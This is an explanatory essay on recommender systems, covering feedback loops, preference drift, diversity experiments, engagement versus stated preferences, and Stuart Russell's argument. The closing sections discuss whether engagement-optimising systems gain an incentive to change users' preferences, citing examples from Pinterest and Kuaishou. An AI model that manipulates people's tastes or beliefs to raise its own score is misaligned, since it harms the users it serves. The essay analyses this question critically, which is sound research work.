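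The two feeds look much alike for the first five weeks. The app could tell the two listeners apart by offering equal numbers of jazz and folk songs in week ten. Jazz would make up 55% of plays for the listener with fixed tastes and 69% for the one whose tastes had drifted. The figure of a tenth a week for drift is made up, and how far real people's tastes drift is the main thing researchers don't know.

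### Models in which tastes run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early mathematical treatment of drifting tastes in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They used "filter bubble" for a system that serves a limited range of content and "echo chamber" for a user whose interest grows or shrinks through repeated exposure. They called an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

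They proved that this happens under mild conditions if a system never stops serving the item. The conditions are roughly that an interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and an interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. In their simulations, systems that knew the user's interests perfectly and served the user's favourites caused degeneration fastest. Random recommendations also caused it, but most slowly. A steady supply of new items can prevent it, because the system then doesn't have to keep serving the same ones.

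Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this model treats items as unrelated, so that liking one jazz song reveals nothing about the next. They modelled a system that uses matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives a score, s, which the system converts into a predicted chance of liking the item, σ(s). In their model, people like an item more often than the system predicts if the score is positive:

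actual chance of liking = σ(s) + γ × (1 − σ(s)) × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily the person is influenced. The function r is largest for moderate preferences and almost zero for firm ones. If s is 0.2, the system predicts a 55% chance, and with γ at 0.5 the actual chance is about 65%. If s is 2, the prediction is 88% and exposure adds only half a percentage point. When s is negative, exposure lowers the chance.

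When people like an item more often than the system predicted, the system raises its estimate, but the next prediction is again too low. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process settles only if the user is completely indifferent to everything, and that even a slight preference moves the user away from that point. In their simulations, people's chance of liking an item moved towards either 100% or zero. Even when only one item in a thousand was problematic, the system showed such items more and more to people who already liked them.

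The proof is only as reliable as its equation, which defines a person's actual taste as the system's prediction plus a push in the same direction. In the model, therefore, even wrong predictions come true. If the system mistakenly gave a man who hates jazz a 55% chance of liking a jazz song, he would like it 65% of the time.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each group. According to a classifier, more than a quarter of the videos these users had seen in one week contained borderline nudity. For one group, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% overall. Facebook had evidently been showing these users more borderline nudity than was good for engagement. That could happen even to a user with fixed tastes, like the jazz listener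 in the first version. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's tastes had drifted.

People may also notice the drift and resist it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) modelled users who click less once their opinions have moved too far from where they started, and showed that this limits the change. The model favours this result because it assumes that opinions return towards their starting point when people stop clicking.

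### Experiments with displayed ratings

Some sites display a predicted rating beside each item, such as 4.5 stars out of five, and experiments show that this number affects the ratings people give afterwards. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review these experiments, many of which they ran, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). The early laboratory studies in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) included television programmes that people rated right after watching them, so poor memory can't explain the results.

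When the researchers raised or lowered the displayed rating, each extra star increased people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars. The effect also appeared for films, songs and jokes. In other experiments, participants listened to song samples and named the price they would pay, from 0 to 99 cents. Each extra star in the displayed rating raised the price they named by almost 20%.

A rating costs nothing to give, so the prices are better evidence that the number changed people's judgement. But they don't prove that anyone enjoyed the music more, because a buyer might take a high rating as a sign that the song will grow on them. Little research has tested whether the effect lasts as long as a day.

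Recommendations seem to influence how much people say they like an item only when they show a numerical rating. Lists of top recommendations without ratings had no detectable effect. Showing people other users' average ratings influenced them about as much as showing predictions of their own ratings, and showing both had no more effect than showing one. Feeds that display no ratings may therefore not change people's judgements in this way.

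These experiments also help show whether recommendations can keep pushing tastes further in one direction. Suppose a woman would give every joke in a series 3 stars on her own, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. She rates the joke 3.35. If the system then predicts 3.35 for the next joke, she rates it 3.12, and the one after that 3.04. The error shrinks because people move only about a third of the way towards the displayed rating. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, people go past the prediction instead, so the loop never settles. The rating experiments don't support that assumption, although repeated exposure to a genre might affect people differently from a displayed rating.

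### Variety for each person and variety for everyone

A recommender can widen what each person consumes and still narrow what the population consumes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of four people who each consume a different item. If a recommender leads all four to consume the same two items, each person has twice as much variety and the group has half as much. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) used models to explain how this could happen. Common recommenders rely on past sales and ratings, so they can't recommend a product with few of either, even to people who would love it, and popular products become more popular.

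In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) describe a randomised experiment on a large North American retailer's website. It covered 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users, according to Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*. "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations reduced the variety of products sold overall compared with no recommendations, but they helped individuals explore and buy more products, Carnegie Mellon University reports.

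Holtz and colleagues found the reverse on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. An algorithm chose one group's podcasts from each person's music listening and demographic details, while the other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same sex, age group and country. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also increased the variety of podcasts streamed across all users by 6.0%, but reduced the variety streamed by the average listener by 11.5%.

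The researchers measured variety by how evenly each person's listening was spread over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. For someone who divided their time equally between two categories, an 11.5% fall would mean moving to a split of about 70 to 30, which is noticeable but far from listening to only one category.

The fall may also overstate the effect on any given person, because the figure covers only people who played at least one podcast. Personalisation led many people who otherwise wouldn't have tried podcasts to do so, and someone who has played only one or two has had little chance to try many categories. The experiment also couldn't measure a feedback loop, because the recommendations stayed the same throughout and the shelf disappeared once a person had played a podcast.

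The two experiments probably disagree partly because their baselines differed. Showing everyone in a demographic group the same ten hits concentrates their listening, so almost any personalised list would spread it out. Shoppers without recommendations had no such common list. Holtz and colleagues also point to differences in algorithms and measures, since variety of podcast categories differs from variety of products.

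*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment, which covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommendation algorithms from before the test, and the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little change for the most obscure.

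The researchers, all Netflix employees, attribute this to how much viewing data each title has. Older algorithms could match hits with their audiences, and obscure titles have too few viewers to learn from. Moderately popular titles have enough viewers for a better algorithm to work out who else would like them. If this is correct, the tendency Fleder and Hosanagar described, for recommenders to favour hits, is partly a weakness of early systems and should shrink as algorithms improve.

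### The "diversity paradox" over two years

Short experiments can't show the long-term effects of the feedback loop between recommendations and people's choices, so Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They started from the records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and ran eight recommendation algorithms for two simulated years, updating them as the simulated users made new choices. They also varied the adoption rate, which is the share of choices that users take from the recommendations.

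After two years, people who relied more on recommendations had more varied consumption, clearly so on Last.fm and only slightly on Amazon. On Amazon, total sales became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, and is 0 if every product sells equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. With one algorithm it was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Under the same algorithm, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. Concentration changed much less on Last.fm.

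The diversity paradox is an apparent rise in the variety of individuals' choices while the group's variety falls. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate constant and followed people through the two years, each person's variety steadily declined with every algorithm and in both datasets. They conclude that the apparent gains for individuals are "illusory".

That conclusion overstates what recommendations cause. Variety declined similarly whether simulated users followed recommendations often or rarely, so the recommendations can't be the main reason. The rule for unaided choices may be the main reason, because it drew 40% of the options from a user's past favourites and another 40% from the most popular items. By the end, simulated Last.fm users who relied on recommendations had more variety than those who chose for themselves, and that difference is the effect of the recommendations.

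The measure of individual variety is also odd because it considers only the items a person has consumed at least once. Someone who plays two artists equally often scores the same as someone who plays 200 equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues note that one algorithm's apparent gains in variety on Last.fm came from people spreading their plays more evenly over music they already knew.

Averages can hide worse results for some groups. Another simulation study, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), found that the feedback loop increased the bias towards popular items more for women than for men. Women were the minority in the data and had supplied fewer ratings.

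### How much users and creators gain

The main benefit claimed for recommenders is that they help people find things they like in a catalogue too large to search. The Netflix model by Zielnicki and colleagues gives a rough measure of this. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix used the kind of algorithm it had ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Most engagement would remain even with random recommendations, partly because people can still search for a title or continue a series. Engagement is only a proxy for how much users benefit, so Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claim about that.

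Shopping data allow a more direct estimate of how much people benefit from recommendations. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a bestseller ranking with a personalised one. Shoppers bought more and also searched more, presumably because each page was more likely to contain something they wanted. Their estimated benefit, after subtracting what they paid, rose substantially, even though the algorithm also gave some weight to the retailer's profit.

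Recommendations that match people with products they like can also weaken price competition. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, found this trade-off in a study of hotel bookings on Expedia. A traveller who sees hotels suited to her tastes is more likely to get one she likes, but if each hotel appears mainly to the people who like it best, it has less reason to undercut the others.

Among creators, the gains seem to go mostly to those in the middle of the market. Both Netflix studies found the largest benefit for works with a fairly large but specific audience. The studies give little support to the hope, held by enthusiasts for online shops and streaming, that recommendations would find audiences for the most obscure works.

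### Filter bubbles

The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the idea that personalisation confines people to a shrinking range of content. A personalised feed leaves most things out, as does a newspaper or a bookshop. A filter bubble is worrying only if people see less variety than they would without personalisation, or if they lose the ability to enjoy anything else.

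Evidence that recommendations reduce the variety people see is mixed. The Spotify experiment supports this for podcast categories, and Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of MovieLens in which both the films recommended and the films people chose became less varied over time. Holtz and colleagues describe an observational study of Spotify by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, which found that people listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves. Listeners who broadened their range over time did so by relying less on algorithms. But this may be because curious people prefer to choose for themselves. The retail experiment, by contrast, found that recommendations led individuals to explore more.

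Even where recommendations are narrow, people find content in other ways. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts that follow every recommendation drift towards extreme political and conspiratorial material, while real users mostly reach such material by other routes, such as links from other websites.

None of these field experiments tested whether people lost the ability to enjoy other things. A streaming service could test this by giving one random group its usual recommendations for a year and another group a more varied selection, then offering both groups the same unfamiliar films. If the first group enjoyed fewer of them, its tastes would have narrowed. If both groups enjoyed them equally, only the first group's recommendations would have been narrow, and the service could fix that by changing them.

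## Whether engagement shows what people want

Companies that rank by predicted engagement can argue that people choose what they value, and that clicks, likes and watch time record those choices. By this reasoning, a feed that increases engagement gives people more of what they value.

The argument relies on revealed preference, which means judging what people want from what they do. The alternative is stated preference, which means judging it from what they say they want. Economists have usually trusted behaviour more, because people's answers often fail to predict what they do, and some people tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. A man who says he loves documentaries but has watched only baking shows for a year might not want a Netflix homepage full of documentaries.

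The argument that engagement shows what people want is most convincing when people give up something valuable to make a choice. A shopper who buys a kettle has spent money on it and has probably thought about whether she needs one. Clicking on a video takes a few seconds, and the next video may start by itself.

### Choosing an article and being glad of it

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tests the premise that people choose what they value. The researchers asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained one model to predict the "actual" ratings and another to predict the "ideal" ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one recommendation, either from one of the two models or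 chosen at random.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
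| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone eventually had to read the recommended article, so the ratings include people who hadn't chosen it. People's choices matched how much they enjoyed the article, but not how much they felt they had benefited from it. A company that kept whichever model got more clicks would have kept the one that left people feeling worse off.

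Clicks are still some evidence of what people want. Both models did better than random recommendations on every outcome, including whether people felt better off. The experiment also tested only one article per person, and people may say that finance tips helped them because they think such tips should help.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to explain how a company could harm users by giving them more of what they consume. They compare the company to the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may want more, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. A host who looks only at how much the guest has eaten will refill the bowl. Refilling it would probably be right if it had held salad.

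In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts first to each post. With probability p, the post appeals to it and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. On average:

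posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts that the reflective self wants. The second covers the posts the user sees after the reflective self has had enough, which take time and bring no value. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose a video app starts with the first feed in this invented example and tests three changes to it. W is 1 throughout.

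| Feed | v | q | p | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Each video more valuable | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Better content and more tempting content both raise the average visit from six videos to nine. Better content nearly doubles the user's benefit, while more tempting content cuts it by three quarters. If the company measures only visit length, it can't tell these two changes apart. It would also reject the change that helps the user most, because that change doesn't make visits longer.

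If the company makes the videos even more tempting and p reaches 5/6, a visit lasts ten videos and the user gains nothing from it. If p rises any further, the reflective self decides not to open the app at all. Use would therefore climb steadily and then drop to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

Companies also track whether people come back. In the model, the user returns as long as the benefit is above zero, whether it is 7 or 1, so this measure doesn't show a decline until she stops returning. Real users differ from one another, so a company would probably lose them gradually as the benefit fell, which would give it some warning.

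A gripping video may also be a good one, so temptation isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The user in the example is then best off when p is about 0.55 and a visit lasts about six videos. A company that maximised time would raise p to about 0.9, and visits would then last more than 14 videos and be worth nothing to her.

The company in this model wants to make users happy. It goes wrong because it infers their happiness from their behaviour, not because it is greedy. A charity would make the same mistake if it wrote a browser extension that re-ranked people's feeds by what they had clicked on before.

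The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who looks back fondly on an unplanned evening of silly videos might disagree, and philosophers dispute how much authority people's desires about their own desires should have. The model also can't show how much of a real feed consists of content that people consume on impulse but would reject on reflection. The time-limit experiment of 2020 suggests that the amount is substantial, although its estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use depends heavily on assumptions about habit.

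That experiment also complicates the contrast between what people do and what they say. Setting a time limit is something people do, and participants gave up money to keep the tool. Their scrolling and their limits revealed different preferences, so revealed preference can't determine which of the two a feed should serve.

### Which tweets people said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether Twitter's engagement-based feed matches users' stated preferences. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random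 order, without being told which feed each came from.

The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier after reading the algorithm's tweets, but also slightly happier. The tweets also made them feel worse about their political opponents.

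These results alone don't show that the algorithm was serving anyone badly, because people might enjoy angry posts and have no way to ask for only the angry ones from the accounts they follow. Milli and colleagues therefore asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

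Twitter's own randomised trials had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised feed than with the chronological one. So the feed that did better on revealed preference, measured by time spent, did worse on stated preference for political tweets. The defence of engagement ranking is stronger for other tweets, since people probably preferred the algorithm's non-political choices by a little more than 0.06.

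The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also judged the emotions in each tweet before saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and labelling a tweet as angry may have made some of them more likely to reject it.

### The values that X's algorithm promotes

What a person wants from individual posts may differ from what they care about in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's feed with users' broader values. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model then judged which values each post in their feeds expressed.

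The researchers calculated which values made posts from accounts a person followed more likely to reach the personalised feed. They then compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the person and one by how strongly the algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

Participants mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.302. But the algorithm's selection of posts from those accounts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.150. It favoured posts expressing obedience to rules, tradition and the security of society, and pushed down posts about caring for others and being dependable. Participants hadn't noticed this, and the values they thought the algorithm promoted had a small positive correlation with their own.

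| Correlation of a person's own values with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the likely cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue. Suppose a woman who cares about tolerance writes an angry reply to a post demanding harsher policing. Because she replied, the algorithm shows her more posts like it.

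Replies were 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X weights them far more heavily than likes. If all the other actions had been likes, and X's predictions had matched what people did, replies would have made up about two thirds of the score from these actions under the 2023 weights and about 42% under the August 2026 weights.

This is a problem for the premise that engagement shows what people value, but only for some kinds of engagement. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. A company could therefore bring its feed closer to those values by changing how much weight it gives each kind of engagement, without surveying users.

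There is little evidence that replies are the cause. The researchers had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. They say an experiment is still needed to test the explanation. The gap between the parties could also have a simpler cause. If the algorithm promotes posts about tradition and security to everyone, it will match Republicans' values better as long as Republicans care more about those things, even if it has learned nothing from replies. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037, and again clearly negative for Democrats.

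The correlation of −0.150 is also weak. The study measures how far the feed is from users' values, but users may still want to read posts that don't match their values. For example, a nurse who cares most about helping people may open X for jokes about football.

The feeds date from 2024, and X has changed its algorithm since. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had cut its recommendations of rage bait to about a tenth. X had not formally responded to the study at the time.

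### Objections to relying on what people say

People may answer a survey as an idealised version of themselves, and then find the resulting feed dull. The news experiment supports this worry, because people enjoyed the "ideal" articles less and fewer of them chose to read one. Yet the same people felt better off after reading, so their stated ideals reflected real preferences, unless they idealised their later answers too.

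Another objection is that people may ask for posts that agree with them. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, putting the ones that person wanted to see at the top. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ten chosen by the algorithm. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. Their feelings about the two parties were no better than with the engagement-based feed.

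There were only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets by opponents to promote. Many tweets also tied, because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show people more of their own side. A platform could therefore respect stated preferences and use a second criterion to choose among posts people want equally.

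Defenders of the companies also point out that no large platform ranks by clicks alone. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms predict how a user would answer a survey question about a post and use the prediction in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep using the platform. X's "not interested" penalty is closer to a stated preference than a click is.

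So modern feeds don't rank posts by engagement alone, but engagement still dominates. Users answer surveys and press feedback buttons far less often than they click, which makes their answers harder to predict. Giving more weight to what people say might not reduce engagement much. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down people's X feeds, users kept liking and sharing posts as much as before.

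### Letting users rank by their values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues built a system that ranks people's own X feeds by the same 19 values (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2026). A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. If a user sets caring to 1 and power to −1, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets 5 − 2 = 3 points. A post that scores 0 for caring and 6 for power gets −6 and goes to the bottom of the feed.

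The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 users saw two unlabelled versions of their feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly picked the feed ranked by that value in 76.1% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. They were right about 90% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was the wish to avoid upsetting others.

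In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, and those who changed more than one did so in 61.5%. If users who couldn't tell the difference guessed and were right half the time, users actually recognised their feed in about 45% of trials with one slider changed and 23% with several. Users who changed many sliders weren't clearly worse at recognising their feed than those who changed a few.

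This is a modest success. Users will struggle to correct settings whose effects they can't see, and most people care about more than one thing. The experiments measured recognition and effort, so they don't show whether anyone would choose to use such a feed for a month.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order of posts was almost unrelated to X's order (rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but that conclusion is stronger than the result supports. X had already selected every post, and sorting them by something irrelevant, such as length, might also produce a correlation near zero.

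People's slider settings correlated only moderately with their answers to a questionnaire about their values (0.39 on average). People's values are therefore a rough guide to what they want in a feed, which is another reason for caution about the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found.

### Why heavy users lean towards the algorithm

According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

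Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered the poll in late August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. But the pattern could also arise without anybody changing their mind. People who like algorithmic feeds have more reason to spend time on apps that use them, while people who dislike them close the app sooner and never become heavy users. Age may also explain part of the difference, since Sky TG24 reports a strong link between age and a preference for chronological order.

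Heavy users of engagement-ranked feeds may approve of them because the feeds suit them, which would support the case for engagement ranking. But if using the feeds led them to prefer this kind of ranking, their approval is weaker evidence, because the algorithm helped to produce it. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to a feed for some months, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X for seven weeks, and asking them before and after which kind they prefer.

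People's actual choices also differ from the poll. Only about a quarter of the participants in that X experiment had been using the chronological feed beforehand, whereas 46% of Americans say they prefer one. X's users in 2023 may have had different tastes from Americans in general. But some people who would prefer a chronological feed probably stay on the personalised one because they have never looked for the setting, and their clicks there count as evidence of what they want.

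## Whether recommendation systems have an incentive to change their users

Heavy users of engagement-ranked feeds may have learned to like them. If feeds can change people in this way, a company could raise engagement by changing what its users like, as well as by finding posts that they already like. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that recommendation systems already change people because doing so raises engagement, although nobody designed them to.

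### Russell's argument

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then pick items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff quotes the passage and asks whether any data support it.

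A system has an incentive to do something, in the sense used here, if doing it would raise the system's score. This implies no desire or intention. The argument needs four premises:

1. The system optimises over time, so its score depends on what users do later as well as on how they respond to the next item.
2. Content alters people's preferences.
3. Some preferences yield more engagement than others.
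4. The training process can find recommendations that move people towards those preferences.

A recommendation system gains from changing a user only if the user then clicks more. Making the user more predictable would not be enough, because someone who ignores every video is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing.

### Why the planning horizon matters

In an invented example, an app shows a woman one video a day, about either gardening or celebrity gossip. She always has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening video. Her chance of clicking on a gossip video starts at 30% and rises by ten percentage points each time the app shows her one, up to 80%.

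| Day | Chance of a click: gardening | Chance of a click: gossip | Expected clicks so far: only gardening | Expected clicks so far: only gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 80% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A system that maximises today's clicks shows the user gardening every day, while one that maximises clicks over ten days shows her gossip from the start. With gossip, she makes 0.3 fewer clicks on average over the first two days, but 1.5 more by day ten. Over any period shorter than five days, showing gossip doesn't increase her expected total clicks.

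Engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A click tomorrow counts γ times as much as a click today, a click the day after counts γ² times as much, and so on. At γ = 0 the system counts only today's clicks. If the woman uses the app indefinitely, gossip becomes the better strategy once γ exceeds about 0.71.

A short-sighted system can still change her tastes. Suppose the app shows her three gossip videos during a royal wedding, and her chance of clicking on the next one rises to 60%. A system that maximises only today's clicks then switches to gossip and keeps showing it until her chance reaches 80%. She ends up with the same tastes as under the far-sighted system, but this system only responded to her current behaviour and never gave up a click to change her. Similar feedback loops can turn a listener's feed into nothing but jazz.

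Two systems can therefore have the same effect on a person, one because it has an incentive to change them and the other because of a feedback loop. The cause matters for prevention, because shortening the time horizon a system optimizes over removes the incentive but not the feedback loop.

### How far ahead large platforms optimise

Recommenders have traditionally focused on short-term results, but some large platforms now train them for longer-term ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does this. The company wants people to keep coming back, but a return visit is a poor training signal because it comes late and engineers can't easily tell which earlier recommendation caused it.

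Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience to maximise its total reward over a series of actions, could in principle handle delayed rewards. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to use in practice because it needs large amounts of data and must choose among an enormous number of items. They looked instead for behaviour during a visit that predicts later visits. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then used it on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring chains of related ones predicted this increase. Skimming many topics was associated with a lower chance of it, after the researchers adjusted for how much people had seen.

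Pinterest's ranking model now credits an image for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with more credit for those that come sooner. In an experiment, rewarding downloads and screenshots in this way raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. The company uses similar rewards in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest model, which ranks images partly by whether people will return to them after saving them. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%.

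*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, designed to maximise the total future value of each pairing of a viewer and a creator. The system earns rewards when the viewer clicks on the creator's videos, watches for long enough, follows the creator or sends a gift, and it can change how high that creator's videos rank for the viewer. Li and colleagues report that it increased both user satisfaction and the platform's profits in live tests.

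The premise that systems optimise over time is therefore true of parts of some large platforms. But most of Pinterest's rewards cover the rest of a session, which is probably too short for much change in taste. In the gardening example, a system that looked ahead only to the end of the day would never show gossip. Kuaishou's system comes closer to what Russell describes, because a viewer who becomes attached to a creator is worth more to the platform later. The reported gains don't show how often the system creates such attachments and how often it introduces people to creators they would have liked anyway.

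### Whether content alters preferences, and which changes pay

The evidence that content alters preferences is mixed. Switching on X's algorithm shifted opinions about the news, and inflated star ratings raised the ratings people gave. But Netflix's recommendations mostly matched people with titles they were already inclined to watch, and no field experiment has tested whether a feed changes what people can enjoy. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite a finding that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random. This suggests users are easy to steer, but they could follow a bad recommendation without coming to like the item.

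zdgroff also distinguishes changing what people want from giving them information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may watch its next 20 videos with the same tastes as before. The distinction matters for the user, but the system gains 20 views either way. It can therefore have an incentive to change what people know, or which accounts they follow, even if their tastes are fixed.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why some preferences might yield more engagement than others. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Both are plausible, but the most profitable tastes need not be extreme. When Wang and colleagues trained Pinterest's home feed to put more weight on engagement with topics outside a person's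 established interests, saves rose by 0.42% and time spent by 0.15%. The share of weekly users who used Pinterest for two or more kinds of interest also rose, by 0.18%. Pinterest therefore seems to profit from widening people's interests.

When Facebook experimented with showing heavy viewers of borderline nudity fewer such videos, their overall interactions rose slightly, which also counts against a simple link between strong tastes and engagement. Neither result is about politics, where Russell thinks the danger lies, and the passage from his book gives no data to show that people with extreme views are easier to predict.

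### Hidden incentives

Even if a recommendation system could score better by changing its users, it might not learn to do so in training. zdgroff doubts that current algorithms can learn this, because the gains from changing someone are small compared with random variation in behaviour and with the gains from showing people what they already like.

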